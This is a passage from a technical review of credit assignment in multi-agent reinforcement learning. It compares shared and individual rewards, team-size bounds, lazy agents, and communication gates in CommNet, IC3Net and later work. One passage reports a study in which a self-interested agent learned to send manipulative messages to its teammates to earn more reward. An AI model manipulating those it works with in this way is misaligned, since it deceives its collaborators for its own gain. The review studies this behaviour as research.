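The term in brackets is the joint advantage of the teammates' actions, given what agent $i$ did. Kuba and colleagues show that the variance of a joint advantage is at most the sum of the variances of the agents' separate advantages, so the bound has one term for each teammate. The discounted sum over the steps of an episode gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma^2)$.

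The bound is consistent with the earlier calculation. If each action affects only its own agent's return, averaging makes every $\epsilon_j$ proportional to $1/n$, so the bound on the extra variance shrinks roughly as $1/n$. But the square of the signal shrinks as $1/n^2$, so learning still takes about $n$ times as many episodes.

The theorem assumes that both critics give exact values, so it doesn't account for the errors of learned critics. It also gives only an upper bound, and teammates whose actions hardly matter add little noise.

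Kuba and colleagues proved that a baseline can remove the team size $n$ from this bound. This baseline averages over agent $i$'s possible actions while holding its teammates' actions fixed, which reduces the bound to $(\epsilon_i B_i)^2/(1-\gamma^2)$. They also derived the baseline with the lowest variance, which gives more weight to actions with a larger $\|\nabla \log \pi_i\|^2$. For a single agent, the same formula gives the noise-free baseline of 9 in the box-pushing example.

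They tested this minimum-variance baseline with multi-agent PPO in StarCraft battles, where each agent controls one unit. On one map it raised the win rate from zero to 90%. They report that it reduced the variability of the gradient's length by 40% in a battle with 27 learning agents, and suggest that the benefit grows with team size. Their measurements don't clearly support this, since the standard deviation fell by two thirds, from 6.67 to 2.20, in a battle with only three agents.

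Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured how the noise grows in a much larger team. In their one-step game, which has as many resources as agents, each agent chooses a resource to serve its demand, and the whole team receives the same penalty when resources become congested. The exact gradient can be calculated in this game, so they could measure how far the sampled gradients scattered around it. The variance rose from 8.9 with five agents to about 5,700 with 1,500, a 640-fold increase for 300 times as many agents, which is slightly faster than linear growth.

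The same paper compares training methods on a task in which agents send computing jobs to servers. With two agents, multi-agent PPO did about as well as a method that adds a low-noise guidance signal from an engineering model. With ten agents, PPO scored −29.4 with a central critic and −28.7 with separate critics, while the guided method scored −9.7 after less than half as many episodes. The guided method's score did not drop sharply as the team grew, so the larger task was probably not much harder in itself.

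Teams of language models have the same problem. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes a shared reward as giving each agent "every other agent's luck" and reports that this noise grows with team size.

### A lower limit on the number of trials

In *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2005), Bagnell and Ng proved a limit on how fast any algorithm can extract each agent's contribution from the team's reward. They call each agent's own reward its local reward and the average of these the global reward. Their theorem covers every algorithm that receives only the global reward, including one that controls all the agents centrally.

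The proof uses a game in which each of $n$ agents chooses once between two actions. One action earns the agent a local reward of 1 and the other earns 0, and a fair coin decides beforehand which is which. There is no other randomness, and the best joint policy earns a global reward of 1. The algorithm runs $m$ trials and must then output a policy whose global reward is within $\epsilon$ of that maximum, where $\epsilon$ is less than 0.05.

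1. The global reward in a trial can take only $n+1$ values, namely $0, 1/n, \dots, 1$. After $m$ trials, the algorithm has seen one of at most $(n+1)^m$ sequences of rewards. If the algorithm is deterministic, the sequence determines its output, so it can output at most $(n+1)^m$ different policies.
2. Take any one of these policies. Since coins decided the right actions, its score is the average of $n$ fair coin flips, which is usually close to 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such averages stray, shows that the probability of scoring at least $1 - 2\epsilon$ is at most $e^{-2(0.5-2\epsilon)^2 n}$. For $\epsilon < 0.05$, this is less than $e^{-0.32n}$.
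3. The probability that at least one of the possible outputs scores this well is at most the number of outputs times the probability for each, or $(n+1)^m e^{-0.32n}$.
4. This is below $1/4$ unless

$$m \ge \frac{0.32\,n + \log(1/4)}{\log(n+1)}.$$

With fewer trials, the algorithm fails on most of the randomly generated games, so it must fail on at least one of them. Bagnell and Ng extend the result to randomised algorithms by treating each string of random numbers as a separate deterministic algorithm.

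For 100 agents, the formula gives 6.6, so the algorithm needs at least 7 trials. For 10,000 agents, the formula gives 347.3, so the algorithm needs at least 348. The bound grows only about 52 times when the number of agents grows 100 times, because of the logarithm in the denominator.

These are minimums, and practical methods may need many more trials. A simple method for 100 agents starts from any joint action and switches one agent at a time, which takes 101 trials. For 100,000 traffic lights with one trial a day, Bagnell and Ng say learning may take on the order of 100,000 days. The minimum from their formula is 2,780 days, or about seven and a half years.

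Local rewards make the same game trivial. Each agent tries one action, sees a 1 or a 0, and knows which action is right, so a team of any size needs only one trial.

### What local rewards make possible

Bagnell and Ng also proved that in longer tasks, where agents affect one another, the number of trials needs to grow only as $O(\log n)$ with local rewards. Going from 100 to 10,000 agents doubles $\log n$, while the lower bound for global rewards rises 52-fold.

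This result assumes that the agents form a network in which each agent's next state depends on at most $B$ neighbours, and that the algorithm knows the network. It also assumes that every combination of an agent's action and its neighbours' states occurs reasonably often during data collection. The number of trials also depends on the length of the episode and on how far an agent's influence can spread within it, so the result is of little use when one agent can quickly affect the whole team.

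The algorithm first estimates how each agent's state changes and what local rewards it receives, then searches for the policy that maximises the average reward in the estimated model. Every trial provides data about all the agents. The number of estimates that must be accurate grows in proportion to $n$, but the chance of a bad estimate falls exponentially with the amount of data, so slightly more data for each agent is enough. The search can still take a lot of computation.

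This algorithm uses local rewards but still maximises the team's average. The $O(\log n)$ result shows that much of the difficulty of learning from a global reward comes from adding the local rewards together before the algorithm receives them. An agent that runs REINFORCE on its individual return uses the same information but maximises that return instead of the team's average, so the result doesn't show that individual returns lead to good team behaviour.

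### Local against global REINFORCE

In the first of two simulations, Bagnell and Ng used teams of up to 400 agents in a noisy version of the game from their proof, where the right action earned a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and the wrong action with probability 0.2. One algorithm estimated the local rewards from the global reward by least squares, and the other observed the local rewards directly. The algorithm that observed local rewards learned from far fewer trials. A gradient method that used the global reward did significantly worse than both.

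The gradient method struggled because each agent's effect on the average reward was small relative to the noise. With 400 agents, one agent choosing the right action raises the average reward by $0.6/400 = 0.0015$. If the agents are still choosing at random, the average has a standard deviation of 0.025, nearly 17 times as large.

The second simulation used SysAdmin, a task in which agents look after a ring of computers. Computers fail at random, and more often when a neighbour has failed. The agents decide which machines to reboot to keep as many as possible running. Bagnell and Ng compared REINFORCE on the global reward with REINFORCE on neighbourhood rewards alone.

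The local version learned much faster with both 10 and 20 agents. The number of samples the global version needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, while the local version needed about the same number at every team size tested, up to more than 100 agents.

However, Bagnell and Ng warn that local REINFORCE need not converge to the best cooperative solution, because it leaves out the cross terms for agents outside the neighbourhood. SysAdmin may suit this method because a failed computer directly endangers only the machines next to it. Local rewards would do much worse in a task where an action mainly benefits a distant agent, as may happen with messages.

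Le and Ta found a similar trade-off in a task where agents must spread out over a set of landmarks. Agents trained on the team total did well in small teams but poorly in large ones, while agents trained on individual rewards coped better as teams grew. They also derived upper bounds on the number of samples that policy gradients need. For agents that do not affect one another, the bound grows as $n^3$ with ordinary gradients on the team total, and as $n^2$ if each agent leaves out the rewards it cannot influence. The same factor of $n$ appears in the simple calculation for an action that affects only one return.

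### How many agents should share a reward?

An agent can also share rewards with a small group rather than the whole population. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) studies how group size affects learning when each member receives the group's average reward.

Radke and colleagues' first theorem describes a benefit of having teammates. In their example, there are two places. Visiting the first earns nothing by itself but switches on a reward at the second, and collecting that reward switches it off. In a team of $n$ agents, an agent visiting the first place receives $r/n$ if a teammate is collecting a reward $r$ at the second place at that moment. The agent therefore gets some immediate reward for a step that would earn it nothing if it worked alone. They prove that in such an environment the probability of receiving this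 reward rises with team size.

Larger groups also receive rewards more often, as *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023) points out. Suppose each agent has an independent 1% chance of earning a reward at each step. The chance that at least one member earns a reward is 9.6% in a group of 10 and 63% in a group of 100. But in the group of 100, each reward is worth one hundredth as much to each member, and most rewards have nothing to do with what a particular agent just did.

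Radke and colleagues prove in their second theorem that as the team grows without limit, its averaged reward approaches a constant and the information in it approaches zero. They measure information by how much an action changes the distribution of returns one would otherwise expect. In a very large team, an agent would therefore receive almost the same reward whatever it did.

This argument depends on the differences between teammates' rewards averaging out. If an action raises everyone's reward, its effect on the average does not shrink as the team grows. A nearly constant reward does not by itself prevent learning, because an algorithm can rescale small differences. The harder problem is that little of the remaining variation comes from the agent itself. With independent returns, each agent's own return accounts for $1/n$ of the variance of the average, or 1% in a team of 100.

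Radke and colleagues tested team size in several environments.

| Environment | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4-States | The two places above, plus two that never give rewards | One agent earned 25.2% of the best possible reward and two earned 66.5%; larger teams did worse than two |
| Cleanup | Clean a river so that apples grow, and collect them | Teams of two or four earned the most |
| Neural MMO | Collect both food and water | One agent learned nothing useful; teams of two to four did best |

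Radke and colleagues estimate that about a third of agents' moves in 4-States were random, because agents explored and because their moves sometimes failed. A team of two was therefore already close to the highest score it could reach.

In Cleanup, teams of two and four divided the work evenly between cleaning and picking apples. In the team of four, the two cleaners worked on different parts of the river. In a team of six, three agents became cleaners, but two of them tended to clean the same stretch. Agents in larger teams also acted more randomly at the end of training, which suggests they had not settled into clear roles.

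These experiments are limited evidence about reward sharing because each environment contained a single team, so adding members also added agents to the environment. A river can support only a limited number of apples, so the average harvest per agent would eventually fall even if every agent learned perfectly. A better test would keep the number of agents fixed and change only which agents share rewards.

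*The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022), from the same line of research, varies how much reward agents share. It gives each agent a mixture of its own reward, its team's reward and the whole system's reward, with adjustable weights. *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* reports that two kinds of mixture earned the most: one with a high weight on the team, and one with a high weight on the whole system and a small weight on the agent's own reward. Both did better than full sharing across the population or pure self-interest.

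### Lazy agents

A team reward can also teach an agent to do nothing. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call this the "lazy agent" problem. It arises when one agent learns a useful policy before the other. The second agent's exploration then interferes with the first agent and lowers the team's reward, so the second agent learns to stay passive.

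They give the example of two football players who learn from the number of goals their team scores. Suppose the stronger player scores with 30% of its shots and the weaker player with 10%. Let $p$ be the probability that the weaker player shoots instead of passing to the stronger one, who then shoots. The gradient for shooting is

$$(0.1 - 0.3)\,p(1-p) = -0.2\,p(1-p),$$

so the weaker player learns to pass. Passing is the right choice at their present skill levels, but a player that stops shooting also stops improving. It might have become the better scorer with practice. If it learned only from its own goals, the gradient would be $+0.1\,p(1-p)$ and it would keep shooting, at the cost of some goals that the stronger player would have scored.

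This kind of laziness arises because the weaker player's gradient already favours passing, not because the signal is noisy. More episodes would only make the player's estimate of that gradient more accurate. Reducing the variance of the team signal therefore cannot fully fix the problem, although noise can make it worse by slowing down the agent that is already behind.

Agents that learn separately from a team reward also receive what Sunehag and colleagues call spurious rewards. In their gridworlds, an agent sees only two squares to either side and four squares ahead. In the Fetch task, the team earns 3 points when an agent picks up an object and 5 when it brings the object back. If a teammate delivers an object out of the other agent's sight, that agent still receives the 5 points and may reinforce whatever it was doing.

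Sunehag and colleagues tested pairs of agents on seven versions of three gridworld tasks, with ten runs of each method. The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, rather than policy gradients. Agents that learned to split the team's value into individual parts did much better than either separate learners trained on the team reward or a single central learner.

Splitting the value did not always prevent laziness. Laziness still appeared when agents had separate networks in a version of Fetch where both had to use the same narrow corridor. Agents that shared weights and received an input identifying their role learned the task perfectly. With shared weights, one agent's experience also trains the other, so a weaker agent is less likely to fall behind.

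Sharing weights caused difficulties in another task, Checkers, where one agent earned the team 10 points per apple and the other earned 1. A single network had to estimate values on two very different scales.

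## Individual and averaged rewards compared in communicating networks

Two systems, CommNet and IC3Net, allow a fairly direct comparison of averaged and individual rewards in teams that communicate. CommNet trains every agent on one reward for the whole team. IC3Net has nearly the same design, but each agent learns from its own reward and decides at each step whether to send a message.

### CommNet

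*Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) introduced CommNet for fully cooperative tasks. The agents share one set of weights. Each agent computes a hidden state, a vector that summarises what it has observed, and broadcasts it to its teammates. The agents exchange messages for $K$ rounds before they act. Let $z_i^k$ be agent $i$'s hidden state after $k$ rounds, and let $c_i^k$ be the message it has received by then.

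1. An encoder turns agent $i$'s observation into its first hidden state, $z_i^0 = r(o_i)$. No message has arrived yet, so $c_i^0 = 0$.
2. The agent updates its hidden state using the incoming message: $z_i^{k+1} = f^k(z_i^k, c_i^k)$.
3. It then receives the average of its teammates' new hidden states: $c_i^{k+1} = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} z_j^{k+1}$.
4. After $K$ rounds, a decoder turns $z_i^K$ into a probability for each action, and the agent samples one.

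Averaging the hidden states that agents send lets agents join or leave the team at any step, but a receiver can't tell which teammate sent what unless the hidden states happen to identify their senders.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues treat the team as one large network that chooses the joint action. They train it with REINFORCE on the team's reward, using a learned baseline.

In the simplest test of CommNet, five agents drawn at random from a pool of 500 each pull one of five levers. They share a reward proportional to the number of different levers pulled, and each agent knows only its own identity. When trained with REINFORCE, CommNet agents pulled 94% of the levers on average, compared with 59% for agents without messages. A single team reward was therefore enough to train useful messages in this game.

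### Backpropagation through the channel

REINFORCE trains discrete messages by trying them out and reinforcing those followed by high returns. CommNet's messages are continuous, so training can instead use backpropagation through the channel to calculate how a small change to a message would have changed the receiver's choice of action. *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication* (2023) describes the loss as travelling back through the channel and giving the other agents feedback.

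Suppose a scout sees prey on its left ($o = 1$) or its right ($o = -1$), equally often, and sends the message $m = wo$. A second agent cannot see the prey and goes left with probability $\sigma(vm)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. It earns 1 for going the right way and 0 otherwise. With $w = v = 1$, it goes the right way with probability $p = 0.73$. When it does, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial m} \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial w} = (1 - p)\,v = 0.27.$$

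Multiplying by the receiver's return and averaging over episodes gives an expected update of $0.73 \times 0.27 \approx 0.2$. This update increases the scout's weight $w$ and makes its message clearer, although the scout never tried a different message. If $v = 0$, the receiver ignores the message and the update is zero, so this method also works only if the receiver has begun to respond to the message.

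Backpropagation changes how messages get credit, but not the objective. Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared CommNet, which learns continuous messages by backpropagation, with agents that send discrete symbols and learn them by policy gradient on the same reward. They used the traffic junction task, where cars must cross an intersection without colliding. With the best type of network, cars collided in 9.4% of episodes without communication, 8.4% with discrete symbols and 1.6% with continuous messages. The training method may not explain the whole difference, because a vector can carry more information than a symbol.

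Most of the message vectors in the traffic junction task were close to zero, even though agents were not penalized for sending messages. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest this is because nobody on a broadcast channel can understand anything if everyone talks at once.

### IC3Net

Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning When to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, made silence an explicit choice. Their system, IC3Net, uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a hidden state $z_{i,t}$ and a memory cell $u_{i,t}$ from one step to the next. Again all agents share weights. At step $t$, agent $i$

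1. samples an action from its policy, $a_{i,t} \sim \pi(z_{i,t})$;
2. samples its gate for the next step, $g_{i,t+1} \sim f^g(z_{i,t})$, which is 1 for sending and 0 for silence;
3. updates its memory from its observation and the message it received, $z_{i,t+1}, u_{i,t+1} = \mathrm{LSTM}(e(o_{i,t}) + c_{i,t},\, z_{i,t},\, u_{i,t})$, where $e$ is an encoder;
4. receives its next message, $c_{i,t+1} = \frac{1}{n-1}\, C \sum_{j \neq i} g_{j,t+1}\, z_{j,t+1}$, where $C$ is a learned matrix.

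A silent agent adds nothing to the sum. The gate is a random yes-or-no choice, so no gradient can pass through the sampling, and REINFORCE trains the gate as it trains any other action. Leaving out baselines, the update is

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_t \sum_i G_{i,t} \left[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(g_{i,t}) \right].$$

CommNet's update has no gate term and uses the shared return $\bar{G}_t$ in place of $G_{i,t}$.

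IC3Net trains the content of a message and the decision to send it (the gate) on different agents' returns. The probability of agent $i$'s action depends on the messages it received, so the first term passes a gradient back to the senders, weighted by agent $i$'s return. The sender's own return weights the gate term. With individual rewards, message content therefore still gets credit for helping a teammate, but the gate does not. This may be why IC3Net can learn useful messages without sharing returns.

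### Training a message against its sender

Backpropagation through the channel can also work against the sender. Suppose the scout and the receiver are rivals, and the scout loses 1 whenever the receiver finds the prey. The receiver's return still raises $w$ by 0.2 on average, which makes the message clearer. An update that served the scout would lower $w$ by 0.2.

Blumenkamp and Prorok derived the update that a self-interested sender needs. It multiplies the gradient of every agent's action by the sender's own advantage:

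$$g_n = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_j A_n\, \nabla_{\theta_n} \log \pi_j \Big].$$

They first trained a cooperative team, then replaced one member with an agent that learned from this gradient while the others stayed fixed. The new agent learned to send manipulative messages and earned significantly more reward than the cooperative team.

In *Learning Multi-Agent Communication through Structured Attentive Reasoning*, Rangwala and Williams (2020) criticise IC3Net because its agents leak information to competitors, so it needs a gate to control the leak. They attribute the problem to central training in which every agent keeps a copy of all the others' networks, including its rivals'. The receiver's gradient makes the leak worse because it trains a rival to send informative messages.

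The gate can stop the leak because it is trained on the sender's return. In the example, the scout loses 0.73 on average if it sends and 0.5 if it stays silent and the receiver has to guess. If the scout currently sends half the time, the gradient for sending is $(0.5 - 0.73) \times 0.25 \approx -0.06$, so it learns to stay silent. But a gate can only block the whole message, so it can't produce misleading messages like those Blumenkamp and Prorok's agent sent. Rangwala and Williams instead leave competitors out of each agent's communication network.

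### Traffic junction

In traffic junction, cars with fixed routes enter a grid at random. At every step, a car either moves forward or brakes. Each car in a collision receives −10, and every car receives −0.01 for each step since it arrived, which discourages traffic jams. An episode succeeds if no cars collide.

Singh and colleagues prevented the cars from seeing one another, so the cars had to rely on messages to avoid collisions. The easy version has up to 5 cars and one junction, the medium version up to 10 cars on a larger grid, and the hard version up to 20 cars and four junctions. The gate was fixed open in this task, so the reward was the main difference between IC3Net and CommNet.

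They also trained agents that could not communicate on each kind of reward. In the published code for IC3Net, the example commands for training these agents on the two kinds of reward differ only in the `mean_ratio` setting, which is 0 for individual rewards. The table gives success rates averaged over five runs.

| Messages | Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Individual | 29.8% | 3.4% | 35.0% |
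| None | Averaged | 30.2% | 3.4% | 47.0% |
| Always sent (CommNet) | Averaged | 93.0% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| Always sent (IC3Net, gate fixed open) | Individual | 93.0% | 89.3% | 72.4% |

With messages, individual rewards added 35 percentage points on the medium version and 22 on the hard one, but nothing on the easy one. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to credit assignment. With 20 cars, a collision between two of them lowers every car's averaged reward by 1, so a car on the far side of the map receives the same penalty as the two that collided. Individual rewards also capture most of what matters here, because a car that causes a collision is usually penalized for it.

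The size of the gap also depends on other training choices. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained CommNet on the team's total reward and reported that it succeeded about 90% of the time with blind cars, in a task with the same grid size, limit on cars and final arrival rate as the medium version. Team rewards can therefore produce a higher success rate than the 54.3% that Singh and colleagues found.

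Without messages, agents trained on the averaged reward succeeded more often on the hard version, by 47.0% to 35.0%. Singh and colleagues suggest that the averaged reward is a better indicator of overall performance when agents can't communicate. A more specific reason may lie in the reward formula. A collision takes 10 points from each of two cars, but waiting mainly lowers the reward of the car that waits. The averaged reward counts both collision penalties, so collisions weigh twice as much relative to delay as they do under individual rewards, and the success rate counts only collisions. Nobody has tested this explanation. Results from the medium version neither support nor contradict it, because cars arrive so often that agents without messages almost always fail.

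### Predator-prey

In the predator-prey benchmark, predators with a limited view search a grid for stationary prey. Each predator loses 0.05 reward per step until it reaches the prey, where it stays. The episode ends when all predators have arrived or time runs out. Singh and colleagues used 3, 5 and 10 predators on grids of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20, with limits of 20, 40 and 80 steps.

The main comparison uses a setting called mixed, where a predator on the prey earns 0.05 per step however many other predators are there. The table shows the average number of steps per episode, so lower numbers are better.

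| Messages | Reward | 5×5 | 10×10 | 20×20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Individual | 16.5 | 28.1 | 75.0 |
| None | Averaged | 16.4 | 28.0 | 77.4 |
| Always sent (CommNet) | Averaged | 9.1 | 13.1 | 76.5 |
| Learned gate (IC3Net) | Individual | 8.9 | 13.0 | 52.4 |

IC3Net took 24 fewer steps than CommNet on the largest grid, but the two systems differ in both gate and reward. An extra experiment in the appendix separates the two effects by using individual rewards with the gate fixed open. The agents took 50.2 steps, about two fewer than with a learned gate, which is less than the variation between runs. The individual reward therefore accounts for the whole improvement over CommNet.

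On the largest grid, adding messages while keeping averaged rewards saved about one step, and switching to individual rewards without messages saved about two, but doing both saved 27. One plausible reason is that with individual rewards, each receiver's own return trains the messages it uses, without noise from the returns of nine other predators.

On the two smaller grids, the choice of reward made almost no difference, and CommNet learned about as well as IC3Net. Averaging adds less noise when there are only three or five agents.

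Singh and colleagues also tested a cooperative setting, where a predator's reward increases with the number of predators that have reached the prey. On the largest grid, IC3Net earned 21.1 and CommNet 20.0, while agents that did not communicate earned less than 6. Because each predator's reward already depends on how many teammates have arrived, averaging rewards across the team adds less.

### StarCraft

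Singh and colleagues also tested both systems in the strategy game StarCraft. In the exploration task, ten medics, which cannot attack, search for one enemy medic under the same reward scheme as in predator-prey. In the combat task, ten marines must find and kill three stronger enemies called zealots. The table gives the percentage of episodes won within 60 steps.

| Task | No messages, individual | No messages, averaged | CommNet | IC3Net |
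|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, 50×50 | 35.4% | 18.0% | 9.2% | 64.2% |
| Exploration, 75×75 | 9.0% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 17.0% |
| Combat | 74.6% | 51.8% | 88.0% | 87.4% |

On the smaller exploration map, CommNet won half as often as agents that were trained on the same averaged reward but could not communicate. Singh and colleagues noticed that CommNet agents tended to gather in one place and explore from there, which is slow. Agents that could not communicate found it harder to gather, so they spread out more. An agent can also learn from an individual reward what its own search achieved, which it cannot learn from an averaged reward.

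The two columns without messages differ only in the reward, and individual rewards did better in all three tasks. CommNet and IC3Net differ in the gate as well as the reward, so comparing them doesn't isolate the reward's effect. IC3Net's exploration results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.7 points on the smaller map and 15.2 on the larger one, where the average was only slightly higher than that.

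In combat, CommNet and IC3Net did equally well. Singh and colleagues point out that staying together and concentrating fire is a simple strategy that wins most battles. A hand-written rule, "attack closest", won 76.6% of the time, although it could see the whole map. They also note that the reward for winning is large compared with the rewards for damaging individual enemies. Every agent receives most of that winning reward, so individual and averaged returns are more alike than in exploration. This can't be the full explanation, since agents without messages still did 23 points worse with averaged rewards.

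### When the gates opened

Singh and colleagues studied the gate by letting the prey share the predators' network and learn alongside them on a 5×5 grid. The prey could not move but could send messages, and it earned 0.05 per step until a predator reached it. The researchers varied how much each predator earned per step once it reached the prey.

| Setting | One predator on the prey | Two | Three | Predators' gates |
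|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Open nearly all the time |
| Mixed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Open some of the time |
| Competitive | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.017 | Rarely open |

The mixed reward is 0 under the paper's general formula but 0.05 in its text. In both cases, the reward does not depend on how many predators have arrived.

These payoffs explain much of the gates' behaviour. Suppose one predator has found the prey and its message would bring a second. In the cooperative setting, the sender's reward rises by 0.05 per step, so REINFORCE trains its gate to open. In the competitive setting, the sender's reward falls by 0.025 per step, so REINFORCE trains the gate to close. In the mixed setting, the message doesn't change the sender's reward, and the gate gets no consistent training signal. Competing predators sometimes sent messages before they reached the prey, when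 exchanging information could still help each of them find it.

The prey learned to stay silent in every setting because revealing its position would end its reward. In the cooperative setting, it sent messages at first and took longer to stop. The predators' returns trained it to make its messages informative, while its own return trained its gate.

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) reports a similar pattern in a game between a sender and a receiver whose interests partly conflict. Communication was proportional to cooperation and could emerge even under partial competition.

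The experiment shows that a gate can learn whether sending benefits the sender, but not whether it benefits the team. A second predator's arrival raises the predators' total reward in all three settings, by 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 per step, so training on the shared return would favor opening the gate in each. Singh and colleagues suggest fixing the gate open in cooperative tasks, because agents almost always need to communicate there and learn faster without a gate to train.

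### Later results on traffic junction

Later papers reported quite different results for the same systems on traffic junction. *Multi-Agent Game Abstraction via Graph Attention Neural Network* (2019) found that IC3Net did much better than CommNet on the hard version. *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) found that IC3Net did no better than agents without messages. Rangwala and Williams trained every system, including CommNet, on individual rewards.

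| Paper | System | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | CommNet | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| | IC3Net | 89.3% | 72.4% |
| *Multi-Agent Game Abstraction via Graph Attention Neural Network* | CommNet | 78.8% | 6.5% |
| | IC3Net | 90.8% | 70.9% |
| Rangwala and Williams (10 and 20 cars) | CommNet, individual rewards | 83.6% | 53.7% |
| | IC3Net | 89.8% | 57.0% |
| *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* | No messages | 79.2% | 48.1% |
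| | IC3Net | 78.1% | 40.5% |

The most useful check comes from Rangwala and Williams, who trained both IC3Net and CommNet on individual rewards. The gap between the two shrank to 6 points with 10 cars and 3 points with 20, both smaller than the variation between runs. This supports the view that most of IC3Net's original advantage came from the reward. However, they did not train CommNet on averaged rewards in the same set-up, so their results don't measure the effect of the reward directly. Their task also differed from the original in its arrival rates and in having cars re-enter the grid after finishing a route.

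In *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, agents without messages succeeded 79% of the time on the medium version, compared with 3.4% in Singh and colleagues' experiments. That paper's medium task must have been much easier to solve without communication, so results on it are less informative about the value of messages. Messages clearly could help on the hard version, where *TarMAC* (2018), a method in which agents also learn whom to address, reached 89.2%, more than twice IC3Net's success rate.

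### A gate that compares beliefs

*When to Communicate* (Kaman, 2026) keeps IC3Net's individual rewards but replaces its learned gate with a fixed rule. REINFORCE gives the learned gate a noisy signal, and Kaman argues that agents should communicate when they disagree about the state of the world.

Each agent passes its hidden state through a small extra layer that produces a belief, $b_{i,t}$, a probability distribution over eight categories. The categories have no preset meaning. Agent $i$ sends a message to agent $j$ if their beliefs at the previous step differed by more than a threshold $\epsilon$:

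$$g_{ij,t} = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \sum_{k=1}^{8} b_{i,t-1}(k) \log \frac{b_{i,t-1}(k)}{b_{j,t-1}(k)} > \epsilon, \qquad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero when the beliefs are identical. All beliefs start uniform, so the rule keeps every gate closed at the first step, although Kaman writes that all agents communicate then.

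The KL divergence is not symmetric, and this can make the wrong agent send a message. In a simplified case with two categories, one agent assigns probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other assigns 50% to each. The divergence is 0.37 from the confident agent to the undecided one and 0.51 in the other direction. With a threshold of 0.5, the undecided agent sends a message and the confident one does not.

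Kaman tested the rule in the mixed predator-prey setting, running IC3Net and each version of the new gate five times. The results on the 20×20 grid were as follows.

| Gate | Average steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learned (IC3Net) | 75.3 | 31% |
| Belief rule, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 75.5 | 28% |
| Belief rule, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | 74.2 | 35% |
| Belief rule, $\epsilon = 0.5$ | 73.8 | 42% |
| Belief rule, $\epsilon = 1.0$ | 75.6 | 35% |

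At its best threshold, the belief rule saved 1.5 steps and raised the success rate by 11 points. The saving is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.8 steps across IC3Net's runs, and choosing the best of four thresholds after seeing the results favours the belief rule. On the 10×10 grid, IC3Net succeeded 88.6% of the time, more often than the belief rule at any threshold.

Kaman reports that the belief gate settled at sending about 38% of the time, while IC3Net's gate kept fluctuating. Over all of training, however, the belief gate's sending rate varied slightly more, with a standard deviation of 0.17 against 0.15 for IC3Net's.

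Kaman could not reproduce IC3Net's original result of 52.4 steps on the 20×20 grid, and suggests that Singh and colleagues tuned their settings in ways they did not report. Kaman's 10×10 results also differed from the originals. IC3Net took 27.2 steps, about as many as the original agents without messages, and CommNet took 37.2 instead of 13.1. IC3Net still beat CommNet on both grids, but the two methods again differed in their gate as well as their reward, and Kaman ran CommNet only once on the smaller grid.

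Kaman also tested a task in which three agents spread out to cover three landmarks. With a threshold of 1.0, the belief version scored −218, against −230 for IC3Net. The gate stayed open at every threshold, so Kaman credits the improvement to better internal representations from the belief layer. But with the gate always open, the threshold should make no difference, and the scores ranged from −238 to −218 across thresholds, a larger spread than the 12-point improvement. Kaman also describes the belief layer as feeding only the gate, which passes back no gradient, so it is unclear how the layer could have improved the policy.

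## Training the decision to communicate on shared returns

IC3Net trains its communication gate on the sender's own return, so the gate learns only whether sending benefits the sender. A gate trained on the shared return also gets credit for what teammates gain from a message. ECNet (2021) trains its gates on the shared return and penalises every message, while its agents learn their other actions from individual returns.

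### The gate's gradient

REINFORCE trains the gate like any other action, so its gradient has the same form as the one for helping a teammate. If an agent sends at a given step with probability $q$, a logistic function of a single number $x$, the expected update to $x$ from a return $G$ is

$$q(1-q)\left(\mathbb{E}[G \mid g=1] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid g=0]\right).$$

Everything depends on the difference between the return with the message and the return without it. Let $\Delta_j$ be the amount by which agent $i$'s message raises agent $j$'s expected return, and let $\lambda$ be the penalty that agent $i$ incurs for sending. The two gradients are

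$$\text{individual: } q(1-q)\,(\Delta_i - \lambda), \qquad \text{shared: } \frac{q(1-q)}{n}\Big(\sum_{j} \Delta_j - \lambda\Big).$$

An agent trained on the shared return learns to send a message if the team's total gain exceeds $\lambda$, whereas with its individual return it learns to send only if its own gain does.

The factor $q(1-q)$ slows learning when the gate is nearly always open or nearly always closed. It is 0.25 at $q = 0.5$ but 0.0099 at $q = 0.01$, so a gate that opens 1% of the time changes about 25 times more slowly than one that opens half the time. A gate that closes early in training may therefore stay closed long after messages would have become useful.

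### One agent knows the secret

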